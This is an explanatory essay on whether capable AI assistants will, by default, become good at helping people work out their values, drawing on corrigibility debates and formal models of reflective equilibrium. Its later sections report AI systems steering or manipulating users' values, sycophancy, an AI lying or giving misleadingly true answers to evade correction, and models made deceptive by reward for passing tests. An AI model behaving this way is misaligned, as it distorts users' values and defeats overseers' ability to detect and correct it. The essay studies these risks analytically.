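# Whether AI assistants become good at helping people reflect on their values as a by-product of general capability

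## What it means to help someone work out their values

People often ask AI assistants like ChatGPT and Claude questions whose answers depend on what they care about, such as whether to leave a job, how to look after an ageing parent, or where to give money. In many of these cases, the person does not know what they want, or would change their mind if they thought for longer. Researchers disagree about whether a generally capable and helpful assistant will also be good at helping people with this uncertainty, or whether the skill needs separate research.

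Helping someone work out their values is difficult because the helper's choice of what to teach can change those values. Stuart Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), a work of AI safety research, gives the example of an ageing billionaire who wants to give his money to a good charity but has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good. He asks his valet to teach him the criteria and then help him choose. The valet could introduce him to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the places where a donation does the most good. He could also have him compare administrative costs, tell him moving stories, play up or play down his ties to his own community, or turn his attention to health, animals or economic development. All of these lessons fit the billionaire's vague ideas, and even if the valet never lied, each would leave him with somewhat different values and probably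 a different charity.

In the field's terms, the billionaire is the *principal*, the person or group on whose behalf an AI (or a valet) acts. Helping him well takes *reflective extrapolation*, which means working out what a principal would value after more information, thought and discussion of a kind they accept. The principal's acceptance matters because a clever enough campaign of persuasion also supplies information and discussion, but it can cause *value drift*, a change in a person's values that they would not endorse if they saw how it came about.

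Armstrong's argument was about *corrigibility*. An AI is corrigible if it helps its principal understand, correct and stay in control of it. He argued that a helper cannot keep the billionaire in control over the long run without first working out what the billionaire values. The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Wei Dai discussed this claim in the comments under his post.

*Capability* is what a system is able to do, and *disposition* is what it tends to do when nobody specially prompts it. A valet might know exactly how to teach the subject fairly and still not do so, out of haste or fondness for one cause. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the same distinction for "human-like philosophy", by which he means philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. An AI system has a skill *by default* if the skill results from ordinary capability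 and assistant training, without work aimed at it. People dispute whether assistants will acquire both the capability and the disposition for reflective extrapolation by default.

### Five parts of the skill

Helping someone work out their values involves several activities, and an assistant could be good at some of them and bad at others. The rest of this report uses a working division, not taken from any published source, into five activities: drawing out what the person now thinks, laying out options and their implications, presenting these without steering, predicting where the person's own reflection would lead, and recognising when their values leave the answer open.

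Drawing out values that a person hasn't stated is harder than asking about them. In another version of the story, the billionaire is dividing his estate among his grandnephews and claims to care only about whether they were kind and considerate. The valet knows that he also values flattery, and that gentle coaxing would get him to admit it. Armstrong asks whether the valet should coax him, and whether he should still try to get the admission if only manipulative conversation would work. Philosophers have an old model for drawing out views without manipulation in Socrates, who helped his pupils turn hunches into explicit beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes how people then tend to endorse some of their clarified notions and find that others conflict and need revising. The same entry gives a reason to look beyond what a person states firmly.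 Someone with far-right commitments may feel some pull towards equality and liberty without much confidence in either, and a helper who recorded only his confident opinions would leave out ideas from which he might have built a different view.

Laying out options and implications draws on general knowledge and reasoning. The billionaire needs to know which charities exist, what evidence supports their programmes, and what each criterion for choosing among them implies. For example, ranking by administrative costs puts a charity with expensive field research near the bottom. Some of this comes close to a *verifiable task*, one whose answers people can check reliably and with little effort, as with a proof or a program with tests. For those parts, training can use a clear *feedback signal*, which is information about whether an output was good. The list of options is harder to check, because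 nobody can list everything and somebody has to decide what to include.

Selecting what a person sees can steer their decision. In Armstrong's example, a billionaire asks for the family photo albums before making his will, but has no time to look through all of them. His valet can tilt the decision by putting a few flattering or unflattering pictures of one nephew on top. A better valet brings a representative cross-section, or asks what the billionaire wants to judge by and selects pictures relevant to that. This works for photographs when the billionaire already has criteria, but much less well for the charity question, where the criteria are what he has asked to learn. Carlsmith describes a sharper form of the problem, in which an AI system can predict that a person will answer A if a question is put one way and B if it is put another. Asking the person which way to put it does not help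 much, because that question also has to be put in some way.

Thinking carefully only partly protects a person from being swayed by how a question is presented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who found that the order and framing of cases swayed professional philosophers' moral judgments, and that neither reflection nor expertise on the topics reduced the effect. A cruder failure is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A sycophantic assistant praises the user's first thought and repeats it back, so no reflection takes place.

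One reader of Armstrong's post proposed judging the valet by his motive. The valet behaves well if he dwells on administrative costs because he has noticed that the billionaire is frugal, but not if he does so because costs are easy for him to assess. Ideally, he would describe every argument that might convince the billionaire and ask which ones the billionaire would endorse. This test would expose a self-serving valet, but it gives less guidance to an honest one, who must still choose which argument to present first. Armstrong doubted that any list of forbidden methods could be complete. Tricks, threats and slanted information are easy to recognise, but banning them would achieve little if a helper could convince anyone of anything in one pleasant hour of conversation. He concluded that one has to compare where the person ended up with where they ought to have ended up.

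That comparison requires predicting where the person's own reflection would have led, and it can even be unclear whose reflection is meant. Armstrong supposes that the billionaire is going senile and partly knows it. He wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but he underrates his decline and has a flattering picture of his younger self. The valet could defer to the man as he is now, as he was twenty years ago, or as he now imagines he was then, and these might lead to different wills. The helper does not need a complete account of the principal's values, which makes the task easier than it first looks. It may be enough to find a range of acceptable outcomes, or to know how the values depend on evidence, for example that the billionaire would drop a given charity if its programme turned out not to work.

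Sometimes reflection would not lead to a single answer. A billionaire deciding where to donate may have values that fit a malaria charity and his home town's hospital equally well, however long he thinks. A good helper tells him so and leaves the choice to him, since giving one confident answer would make the choice for him. To recognize such cases, the helper needs some account of what it would mean for a person to finish reflecting.

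### Reflective equilibrium

The best-known account comes from moral philosophy and centers on *reflective equilibrium*, the state a person reaches by adjusting their judgments about cases and their general principles until they fit together. John Rawls made the idea famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), building on earlier work by Nelson Goodman. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, describe a back and forth in which a person starts with some views on a theme, tries to bring them under a few principles, and revises the views or the principles when they conflict.

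Suppose the billionaire thinks that distance should not matter to a donor, and also that he ought to support the hospital in his home town. He finds the principle "give wherever a dollar relieves the most suffering" attractive. It accounts for his view about distance but conflicts with his view about the hospital. He can move closer to equilibrium either by giving up his view about the hospital or by amending the principle to allow for obligations to a community.

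Philosophers distinguish a narrow form of the method from a wide one. In the narrow form, a person looks for principles that match their initial judgments and makes only minor corrections. In the wide form, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics, and may end up far from where they began. Rawls wanted people to start from *considered* judgments, made when they are reasonably well informed, not frightened or upset, and have no stake in the result. He also thought that nobody could survey every relevant principle and argument. A helper's choice of what to bring up is therefore part of the method.

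According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls allowed that the method may not lead even a single person to a unique equilibrium, and that the course of reflection may affect the principles the person settles on. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) shows how this can happen. When a principle clashes with an intuition about a case, a person can ignore the intuition, put the case off, change the principle, or become more tolerant of exceptions to it. Suppose Tweedledum and Tweedledee start with the same views and have considered the same cases, but at the first clash Tweedledee ignores his intuition while Tweedledum changes his principle. Both have applied the method correctly, yet from then on they may drift towards different equilibria. In the paper's computer simulations, agents working alone tended to diverge, and some still did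 when they shared intuitions, starting principles or ways of handling conflict. An assistant that habitually suggests one of the four responses would push its users towards some equilibria over others, probably without anyone noticing.

### A formal model, and who sets the weights

Talk of views that "fit" is vague, and for a long time critics could complain that the method had no definite content. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, answered with a model that a computer can run. A topic is a fixed pool of sentences with logical links between them. The person's commitments, *C*, are the sentences they accept, and their theory, *T*, is a consistent set of sentences that serve as principles. *C*₀ stands for the commitments they began with. The model scores any combination of commitments and theory as follows:

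Z(C, T | C₀) = α_A · A(C, T) + α_S · S(T) + α_F · F(C | C₀)

*A* is account, or how closely the commitments match what the theory implies. *S* is systematicity, which is high when a few principles imply many sentences. *F* is faithfulness to the starting commitments, which falls when the person drops or denies one of them but not when they add new ones. The three weights are zero or more and add up to 1. The simulated person picks the theory that scores best given their commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory, and so on until nothing changes. The score never falls during this process, and the process always stops. The state with the highest possible score counts as a reflective equilibrium only if its theory and commitments are also consistent with each other.

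Suppose the billionaire could finish in either of two states. In X, he has adopted a single tidy principle and given up several of his beliefs about charity. In Y, he has kept most of those beliefs under a looser, more complicated set of principles.

| End state | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score with weights 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | Score with weights 0.35, 0.10, 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
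| X | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Y | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

Beisbart and colleagues use the weights 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10 in their own examples, and with these X wins comfortably. If the weights for systematicity and faithfulness are swapped, Y wins by the same margin. A helper who prefers tidy principles will guide the billionaire to X, and one who respects what he already believed will guide him to Y. The helper's method can therefore decide the outcome, even though neither helper has made a mistake of fact or logic.

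The paper also gives a smaller example of this effect. An agent begins with five commitments and can choose between two rival principles, each of which implies three of the commitments, contradicts one and leaves one undecided. In the run the paper describes, the agent adopts one of the principles and at first keeps the undecided commitment as a second, separate principle. It then drops that commitment because the gain in simplicity outweighs the loss. On the paper's formulas, the agent's state scores about 0.987 with the commitment and about 0.992 without it. If the weights for systematicity and faithfulness are swapped, the score with the commitment is still 0.987, but the score without it falls to 0.955, so dropping the commitment would lower the score.

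Beisbart and colleagues leave open who should set the weights, which is a question for *metaphilosophy*, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it good. They consider whether the method itself requires particular weights, whether the weights vary with topic and context, or whether each person is free to choose them. The last option suits a helper best, since the helper can try to infer the weights from how someone has changed their mind before. But if a man has never thought hard about charity, the helper has little evidence for inferring his weights on that topic.

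Even with the weights fixed, more than one outcome can be possible. In the example with five commitments, the two rival principles are symmetrical and two end states tie for the best score, so the model picks between them at random. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, measured how common this is by running the same model on thousands of randomly generated problems, with weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. Of 13,621 set-ups that reached a full equilibrium, in which the theory implies all of the commitments and nothing else, 10,440 had a single outcome. In the other 3,181, a little under a quarter, the same starting commitments and weights could lead to more than one.

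Even when a person's values do not fix the answer, a helper can usually still rule out a good deal. In a further set of 30,879 simulations, Freivogel found only 8 in which one agent's possible outcomes, taken together, included every sentence in the pool and its negation. The proportions are weak evidence about real people, because the problems contained only seven sentences and no moral content, and Freivogel expects realistic cases to have more ties. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested several versions of the model and concluded that its behaviour depends crucially on details such as the size of the sentence pool and the weights. The model also fixes its pool of sentences at the start, so it leaves out the discovery of new options and cases, which is much of what the billionaire wants from his valet.

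### Why the skill matters even if there are no moral facts

*Moral anti-realism* is the view that there are no moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes. It can seem to make helping people work out their values pointless, because there would be nothing for an assistant to get right or wrong.

The conclusion does not follow. If there were moral facts, a helper might in principle find the answer without considering how the billionaire reasons, much as a mathematician can check a proof without asking how the client thinks. If there are none, an answer can be right for him only if he would reach it through his own reflection, carried out in a way he accepts. A helper who reasons flawlessly in some other way will then give him somebody else's answer. To help him at all, the helper must follow his way of reflecting, including the weight he gives to tidy principles and old convictions.

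Carlsmith illustrates this by asking whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. He doubts there is a single correct way to extend existing moral practice to this case. People may still care a great deal about extending it by their own method, because it is theirs, and they may have no clear idea what that method is. Reflective equilibrium also makes sense without moral facts. Rawls called it "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose objective moral truths, though other philosophers combine the method with moral realism and treat its results as evidence about what is truly right.

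An anti-realist could still argue that if attitudes are all there is, those the valet instils are as good as any others, and the billionaire will be content with them afterwards. But the billionaire also has attitudes now about how his views should change. Most people would object to a helper who reshaped their values without telling them, and an anti-realist has no reason to ignore that objection. This reply protects people only so far as they have views about how they want to be influenced, and the billionaire's may be as vague as his ideas about charity.

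A helper can follow a person's way of reflecting without copying every mistake in it. If the billionaire's verdict depends on which of two charities he hears about first, and he regards the order as irrelevant, a helper who exploits the order departs from his way of reflecting.

In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the ambitious form of this idea, *coherent extrapolated volition*, as a goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown closer together and were more like the people they wish to be, to the extent that those extrapolated wishes agree. An assistant that helps one person think has a far smaller task, because it extrapolates only that person's wishes, and the person can hear the result and reject it.

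## The view that a capable, helpful assistant will have the skill anyway

Some researchers expect that ordinary progress in AI will produce assistants that are good at helping people reflect on their values, without research aimed at that skill. The arguments for this view are scattered across blog posts and comment threads, and most of the writers were discussing larger questions, such as how people can stay in control of AI or whether AI can do philosophy. Five of their arguments bear on help with a person's own values. The argument from helpfulness concerns what an assistant will try to do, while the arguments from division of labour, transfer, evolution and prediction mostly concern what it will be able to do. A reader can accept any one of the five and reject the rest.

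### Helpfulness

In *Corrigibility* (2017), Paul Christiano wrote that he would like AI systems to help him find out whether he built the right AI, stay informed about its behaviour, "make better decisions and clarify my preferences", and keep control of his resources. He called an AI corrigible if it helped in all these ways, whereas many people use the word for an AI that merely lets its owner switch it off. His concept therefore included help with one's own values from the start.

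He had in mind an "act-based" AI, which serves its user's short-term preferences, meaning roughly what the user would want it to do now, rather than pursuing some distant outcome on the user's behalf. These preferences include having an assistant that keeps them informed and does not manipulate them. If users are regularly unhappy with the AI on this score, it has misjudged the preferences it is trying to satisfy, so nobody has to add a special rule. The billionaire, for instance, wants to understand charity better, and he would be angry to learn that his valet had slanted the lessons. A valet who sincerely tries to do what his employer would want next will therefore try to teach him fairly.

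The AI does not need to know the person well for this to work. Christiano considered an AI that predicts how its user would answer the question "how happy would you be if I did this?" He thought that if the AI were considering an action because it would manipulate the user, it could easily predict that the user would object. He also expected small mistakes to shrink, because even an AI with a rough idea of what its user wants can tell that the user would like it to have a better one, so it will look for corrections. He called this a "basin of attraction" and compared such an AI to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, who is in much less danger than someone on a balance beam.

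In *Ambitious vs narrow value learning*, Christiano explained how an AI could help with someone's values before it knew what they were. An ambitious value learner would know a person's long-term preferences well enough to keep pursuing them after the person died. He thought this was very hard, partly because people are uncertain and inconsistent about questions such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's. A narrow value learner learns more immediate aims, for example that someone wants an appointment on Tuesday and does not want to inconvenience anybody.

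Christiano argued that narrow learning would achieve more than it first appears to. One of people's nearer aims is "better understanding the world and what I want", and an AI could use all its ingenuity to help with that. It could also correct mistakes in a person's thinking, since these presumably frustrate something the person is trying to do at the time. If the billionaire is comparing two charities and counts one programme's results twice, his valet can point this out without knowing whether he will end up favouring health, animals or his home town. Christiano suggested combining such corrections with plenty of time, a large community of advisers and automated tools. One could then call an outcome valuable to the extent that the person would judge it valuable after this deliberation.

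But Christiano's test catches only a valet who picks a lesson because it will manipulate the billionaire. In Armstrong's charity example, the valet can be honest and the billionaire would approve any of the lessons in advance, even though they lead to different values.

Correcting errors is difficult in a similar way. Everyone would agree that counting a result twice is a mistake, but if the billionaire lets loyalty to his home town outweigh a larger benefit elsewhere, one helper will see a bias to correct and another a commitment to respect. Christiano limited narrow learning to improvements that people would reliably recognise as improvements. He counted it as an advantage that the AI need not draw conclusions where people's intuitions conflict, but those are often the cases in which people want help.

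His claim is also conditional, since he wrote that a benign act-based agent will be corrigible "if we want it to be". A user who wants praise for his first idea has a short-term preference too, and an assistant that serves it will be sycophantic. A defender can reply that only the preferences a user would have on reflection should count, because users cannot always tell when someone is misleading them. But then the assistant already needs some skill at working out those preferences to be helpful, so helpfulness cannot explain where that skill comes from. The argument still gives a good reason to think that an assistant which really tries to help will also try to help with values.

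### Division of labour

Perhaps an assistant can do most of what is needed to help people reflect on their values without any philosophical judgment of its own. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who now works full-time on AI safety, took this view in a comment thread under Toby Ord's *How well does RL scale?* (2025). The essay argued that language models gain little from reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for the computing power it takes. In the thread, Wei Dai asked why people with philosophical training were doing this sort of work while the philosophical problems of AI safety remained open.

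Thornley answered that those problems are very hard. For each one, a philosopher has to think through at least ten papers and probably write a book, and is still likely to end up with only a best guess. Derek Parfit spent decades on *On What Matters*, trying to settle the main questions of ethics, and few other philosophers came to agree with him. Thornley was more optimistic about waiting for AI that can help.

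He expects that an aligned AI will probably be a corrigible assistant with no philosophical views that it wants to act on. Asked a question, it could list the possible views, explain why they are mutually exclusive and exhaustive, and give the most serious objections to each, the replies to those objections, and so on. He argues that human philosophers are slow because each can work through only a small part of this in a lifetime. They also make errors, so their successors cannot trust even that part, and checking it takes nearly as long as producing it. An AI could cover far more of the views and arguments, and people would decide what to believe.

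Someone replying to the post *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* suggested a similar arrangement, with the work divided among several systems. Some would do philosophical research without any stake in the results, some would use those results to plan on behalf of people or institutions, and some would only follow instructions. The person acknowledged that this arrangement might still run into the conflict in the post's title. In a *Metaphilosophy* article, Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros expect AI tools to speed up philosophical progress considerably, and they compare the tools' possible effect on the field to that of writing. They only partly support the default view, because they also argue that philosophers have an obligation to help develop the tools.

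For the billionaire, the map would set out criteria for judging charities, with the arguments for and against each. That would give him much of what he asked his valet for, and he would still make the decision himself.

Dai replied that the tree of arguments grows exponentially, and that nobody knows how much of it one must explore to solve a problem. For example, if every view attracts five serious objections, every objection five replies, and so on, the tenth level under a single view contains almost ten million points. Somebody has to choose which branches to follow, and Dai thinks this takes intuition that an AI may lack. The AI might also produce more than anyone has time to read, and many people would then be tempted to let it draw the conclusions as well. He also pointed out that philosophers who have read the same literature often disagree about what it shows.

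This last point matters less when the question is about a person's own values. Two billionaires who study the same chart and give to different charities may both have chosen well, because they care about different things. But if there is one correct theory of population ethics, two careful readers who reach different theories cannot both be right.

The size of the tree is a more serious problem. A man making his will has a few afternoons, so he will see only a tiny part of any full tree. He can read less by steering the search himself. If he looks at five replies at each step and follows the one that matters most to him, he reaches the tenth level after reading fifty points. But the assistant still picks the five, and an early choice determines what he sees later. This is the same problem as with the valet and the photo albums, on a much larger scale. Dividing the labour therefore helps most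 with laying out options and implications, but it leaves the assistant with a good deal of influence over which ones the person considers.

### Transfer and human evaluation

Dai wrote *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* when image generators could paint convincing landscapes but gave people six fingers or two thumbs. He listed some reasons people had given for this. Hands take many poses, other objects often hide part of them, and they occupy few pixels in most photographs, so the training data contained little that was useful. He thought philosophy was also a small share of the data, with little good material and a lot of bad. But he thought philosophy lacked the advantages that meant hands were bound to improve: anyone can spot a bad hand, developers can take more photographs, and people understand how hands work.

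A commenter asked why competence should not come "by default", since a model can learn from the existing philosophical literature and apply abilities it has picked up elsewhere, which is called transfer. Human evaluation can then improve the results. In the most common method, people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. In debate, another method, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. The commenter also expected people to notice if an AI was bad at philosophy and to be unwilling to give it power, much as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. The commenter added that any worry about answers that look good but are not applies to economic policy too, and would rather work on the general problem of rewarding accurate and honest answers than on philosophy.

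In some ways this argument applies better to personal values than to philosophy. Models are trained on a great deal of text in which people talk each other through decisions, including advice columns, memoirs and novels as well as books on ethics. Much of the skill is restating what someone said, pointing out an ambiguity or asking what a word means to them. Language models already do a lot of this kind of work, and their developers have commercial reasons to keep improving it. But the training text contains plenty of bad advice that isn't labelled as bad.

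Dai replied to the commenter that he was unsure about many of the questions, and that the uncertainty itself left "a lot of room for risk". His main reply to the comparison with economics was that countries can probably recover from bad policies but might not recover from some philosophical mistakes. For instance, if people could make their values permanent, many might do so to show loyalty to a religion or an ideology. He also worried that developers would optimise AI systems for persuasion, and that people would have no defence against bad but convincing philosophical arguments. Another participant added that most people can easily judge a picture of a hand and will agree about it, and that he knew of no similar check for philosophy.

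Image generators did get much better at hands, as Dai had predicted and later noted in a comment. He added that leading models of early 2025 still could not count fingers. Shown a picture with eight fingers, three of them answered ten and a fourth answered twelve. The example is small and soon became outdated, but it shows that AI can be good at producing something and still be bad at inspecting it.

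Thornley, who is otherwise optimistic, also offers some evidence against easy transfer. He says he would have expected skill at mathematics to carry over to formal philosophy more than it has. He suggests this may be because developers cannot reward correct philosophy as easily as correct mathematics, and because the text that models learn from contains little bad mathematical reasoning but a huge amount of bad philosophical reasoning.

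The commenter's claim that people would notice incompetence seems right for some failures. The billionaire will notice if his valet misunderstands the question or has never heard of malaria charities. He is unlikely to notice that a week of conversation about administrative costs has made him care about them more than he otherwise would have. He will judge the lessons by the values they gave him, and he may well be delighted with them. Other people can check a bad mathematician's errors, but the main person assessing this kind of help is the one whose judgment it may have changed.

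### Evolution

Humans can do philosophy, although evolution never selected them for it. In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous writer who was a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, argues from this that very advanced AI should be expected to do philosophy better than people do. Our ancestors did not have more children by correctly answering Newcomb's problem, a well-known puzzle about rational choice. Evolution made people clever and gave them various intuitions because these helped them reproduce, and philosophical ability was a by-product. AI developers are at least trying to build systems that think clearly about important subjects, so they are selecting for something closer to philosophical ability than evolution did.

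The analogy is also a reply to the claim that nobody can train an AI on questions whose answers nobody can check. People know many things they cannot verify directly, for example that stars continue to exist after they leave the visible universe. Whatever lets people know such things might also be available to a machine.

Bentham's Bulldog is unsure whether superintelligence would bring exceptional philosophical ability, and estimates a roughly 60 percent chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. In case superintelligence does not bring that ability, the post describes other routes, including a ladder of AI evaluators and a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman to find the best reasoning methods by testing them on questions with checkable answers.

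The author's own main doubt is that careful reasoning may bring only coherence. Someone can remove every contradiction from their beliefs and still be wrong if they started with wrong ones. Evolution gave humans intuitions as well as reason, and an AI might lack the intuitions it needs. A being that cannot feel pain might not be able to see what is bad about it. The author replies that models probably absorb many human intuitions from human writing, and that current models already agree that intense, pointless pain is bad.

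A lack of true starting points matters less when someone is working out their own values, because their own convictions are the right place to start. Coherence can even be dangerous, because a helper who puts too much weight on systematicity, as in the formal model of reflective equilibrium, can lead the billionaire away from things he has believed all his life. An AI that reasons towards consistency might do this to everyone it talks to. To avoid this, it would need to know how much inconsistency each person is willing to live with, and general intelligence does not obviously supply that knowledge.

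The comparison with evolution is also less clear for this skill than for abstract philosophy. Living in groups probably rewarded people both for understanding what others wanted and for persuading them. Both abilities are common, but understanding what someone wants without trying to persuade them takes a good deal of restraint, which counsellors and therapists train for years to acquire. The human case shows that general intelligence makes the skill possible, but not that the skill comes without special effort.

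### Prediction

What a person would value after careful reflection is, at least in many cases, a fact about that person. AI systems are getting better at predicting people, and a sufficiently good model of someone should include this fact along with their habits and tastes. This is a reason to expect AI to get better at helping people with their values as it becomes more capable. The argument does not assume that moral facts exist, so a moral anti-realist can accept it.

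Christiano relied on something like this view in *Corrigibility*. He wrote that an AI becomes less likely to mispredict its overseer as it becomes smarter, so if early systems predict people well enough to be corrigible, their successors should too. Bentham's Bulldog makes the related point that moral truth should be easier for an AI to discover if it depends on our attitudes, because people can in principle verify what someone would care about in a given situation.

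A system that learns to predict human writing may form a concept of how a person's values are likely to change, because this would help it predict what they write. People often describe the person they would like to be, usually badly, and then act partly on that description. Someone who understands what they are trying to say can better predict what they will say and do next. Friends do this when, for example, one can tell that another will regret taking a job.

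A good predictive model would contribute to all five parts of the skill, but very unevenly:

| Part of the skill | What prediction supplies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out what the person thinks | A good guess at values the person has not stated | Whether and how to raise them |
| Laying out options and implications | An idea of which options the person would find relevant | Knowledge of the options themselves |
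| Presenting without steering | A forecast of how each presentation would affect the person | A reason to choose one presentation over another |
| Predicting where reflection would lead | The forecast itself, for a given way of reflecting | Which way of reflecting to use |
| Recognising when values leave the answer open | A range of possible end points | Whether the range reflects the person's values or the model's ignorance |

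The gap in presenting without steering is the most worrying. A valet who can foresee how every story and statistic will affect the billionaire can use that knowledge to avoid pushing him or to push him. Better prediction improves both abilities. Which one an assistant uses depends on its disposition, and the argument from prediction gives no reason to expect a good disposition.

Even a perfect predictor of where reflection leads could not determine which reflection should count. The billionaire might favour a malaria charity after a month with effective altruists and the local hospital after a month with his family. If he has a firm view on which month should count, the predictor can use it, but he may not have one.

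Suppose the model gives the malaria charity and the hospital equal odds. The billionaire's values may leave the choice open, in which case a good helper would tell him to choose freely. But if his values settle the choice and the model has too little information about him to predict how, a good helper would keep asking questions. In *Ambitious vs narrow value learning*, Christiano doubted that "what I want" has any unified answer in many hard cases, so the difference will often matter.

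People also can't easily check such forecasts, even though the forecasts are in principle about them. An assistant could write down a prediction, let the person think for a month and compare the prediction with the person's conclusion. This would work for everyday decisions. But nobody can reflect twice from the same starting point, so the person would learn only where one course of reflection led, not where others would have led. An ageing man who wants to decide as he would have in his prime cannot run the test at all.

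Sharing even a correct forecast might be a mistake. If the valet announces on the first day that his employer will eventually choose the malaria charity, the billionaire may simply accept it and never do the thinking that would have led him to that choice. The forecast is more useful as a check on the valet's own teaching, since he could use it to notice when his lessons were leading his employer to a conclusion the employer would not have reached alone.

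### Convergence on wisdom

David Dalrymple, known as davidad, goes further than any of these arguments. He used to direct Safeguarded AI, a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said that there are facts about what is good, that wisdom is the ability to perceive them, and that highly capable AI systems are on course to become wise. He has questioned new language models about this for years and began to see progress in 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. He also cites experiments in which models trained to write insecure computer code began to praise Hitler. He takes these to show that models represent good and evil along a single direction, so training in one virtue strengthens the others. But he thinks the result still depends on how developers train the models. In his view,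 too much reward for passing automatic tests makes them deceptive, and two later versions of Claude Opus were a step backwards. He says his evidence of wisdom in models is too personal to pass on to anyone else. His claim also depends on moral realism, because without objective moral facts different minds have no common truth to converge on. And if such facts exist, an AI that perceives them might guide the billionaire towards what is good and away from the answer he would have reached through his own reflection.

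## The view that the skill needs research of its own

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who moved from cryptography to decision theory and AI safety, has argued for many years that people should not count on AI becoming good at philosophy by default. In his view, an AI could surpass people at science, programming and persuasion and still be poor at the kind of thinking people need when they are unsure what to value. He wants researchers to make progress on metaphilosophy, the study of philosophical reasoning itself, before anyone depends on AI for help with that kind of thinking.

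In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai (2019) claimed that a good future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right, and that every way he knew of doing this with AI could easily go wrong. Most of his examples concern the long-term future of civilisation, and an ageing man choosing a charity does not have to settle such questions for everybody. But Dai's doubts are about how anyone could train or check an AI's philosophical ability, and an assistant that helps with personal values needs some of that ability.

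### Why ordinary training might not produce it

Dai starts from the claim that people often fail to recognise good philosophy. One of his examples is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has set out two boxes. The open box holds a thousand dollars. The closed box holds a million if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and otherwise nothing. Many professional philosophers would take both boxes, because the choice cannot change what is already inside them. Dai thinks this is a mistake, and he treats its popularity as evidence that even experts reason badly. Those philosophers would say that Dai is the one reasoning badly. The lack of an agreed way to settle the dispute supports his claim better than the supposed mistake does.

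He adds that nobody can yet say what makes philosophy good. Mathematicians know what a proof is and can check one line by line, even if they could never have found it themselves, but philosophers have nothing comparable for their arguments. Reflective equilibrium is a partial account, but two people who weigh considerations differently can both follow it faithfully and reach opposite conclusions.

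If people cannot recognise or define good philosophy, training has no agreed target. Raters will reward the arguments that convince them, including bad ones. Dai suggests that a model might learn to do good philosophy from its training text and then lose the ability when developers train it to please raters. The developers might never find out, since a model that is good at producing plausible arguments will make its bad philosophy look plausible too. Dai also expects developers to spend more on technical ability if the market demands it. He concludes that relying on AI to be good at philosophy by default is very risky, which is a weaker claim than predicting that it will be bad.

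The argument needs adjusting when the question is what one person values. If there are no moral facts, a helper has to follow that person's way of reasoning and doesn't need a theory that holds for everyone. One participant in the online discussions of Dai's work proposed a version that fits this case better. An AI can have almost any final goals, so its makers have to deliberately give it the ones they want. The same may be true of its starting assumptions about what is likely and its way of making decisions. If so, an AI could reason without error and still do philosophy in a way its users would reject. The weight a person gives to tidy principles over old convictions seems to be another thing an AI's makers would have to deliberately account for, with the added difficulty that the right weight differs from user to user.

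### Honest persuasion

Dai had raised a related point in 2018, in the comments under Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility*. Christiano opened the exchange by granting that nobody had yet defined corrigibility precisely or found a training method sure to produce it. Armstrong had worried about an AI that could convince anyone of anything in a pleasant hour. Christiano replied that, however pleasant the hour, he would not want an AI to make him value something without his knowledge. If he suspected this, he could ask the AI what it was trying to achieve in the conversation. If it answered that it wanted him to adopt some value X, he would tell it that it had misunderstood him and should be careful about influencing his beliefs, and it would change its behaviour.

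This kind of correction is why Christiano thought corrigibility had a basin of attraction, in which small mistakes shrink over time. An AI could avoid correction by lying, but he expected further questions to turn up inconsistencies, so the AI would need an elaborate set of lies. He hoped a series of such tests would separate an AI that was behaving well from one that was deceiving its user, with no unclear cases in between.

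Armstrong thought this was a better version of corrigibility than any he had seen, but of little use when the AI has to work out what the user's preferences are, as in the charity example. He also pointed out that a truthful answer can easily mislead. A scheming valet asked about his aims could say, without lying, that he wants to help his employer write the best possible will.

Dai's objection applied even without scheming. He imagined an AI that openly tells Christiano he probably ought to value X and offers to go through the most important arguments on both sides. The AI is completely honest, but its understanding of moral philosophy is biased, so it gives too much weight to some types of argument and too little to others. It also tries to make the arguments easy to understand, which unintentionally makes them very convincing. Christiano could ask as many questions as he liked, get honest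 answers, notice no problem and end up wrongly believing that he should value X.

For example, a valet might sincerely think that arguments based on numbers are serious and arguments based on loyalty are sentimental. He spends an hour on the cost of saving a life in different countries and two minutes on the home-town hospital, and everything he says about both is true. If the billionaire asks about his aim, he can truthfully answer that he is trying to present both sides. The valet has no bad motive for Christiano's tests to detect.

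Dai then asked which user the AI should be corrigible to. If it is the user as he was before the conversation, there is no basin of attraction, because once the AI has talked him into X, nothing pushes the AI back towards what he used to believe. If it is the user as he is now, there may be a basin, but the AI can move it by changing his mind.

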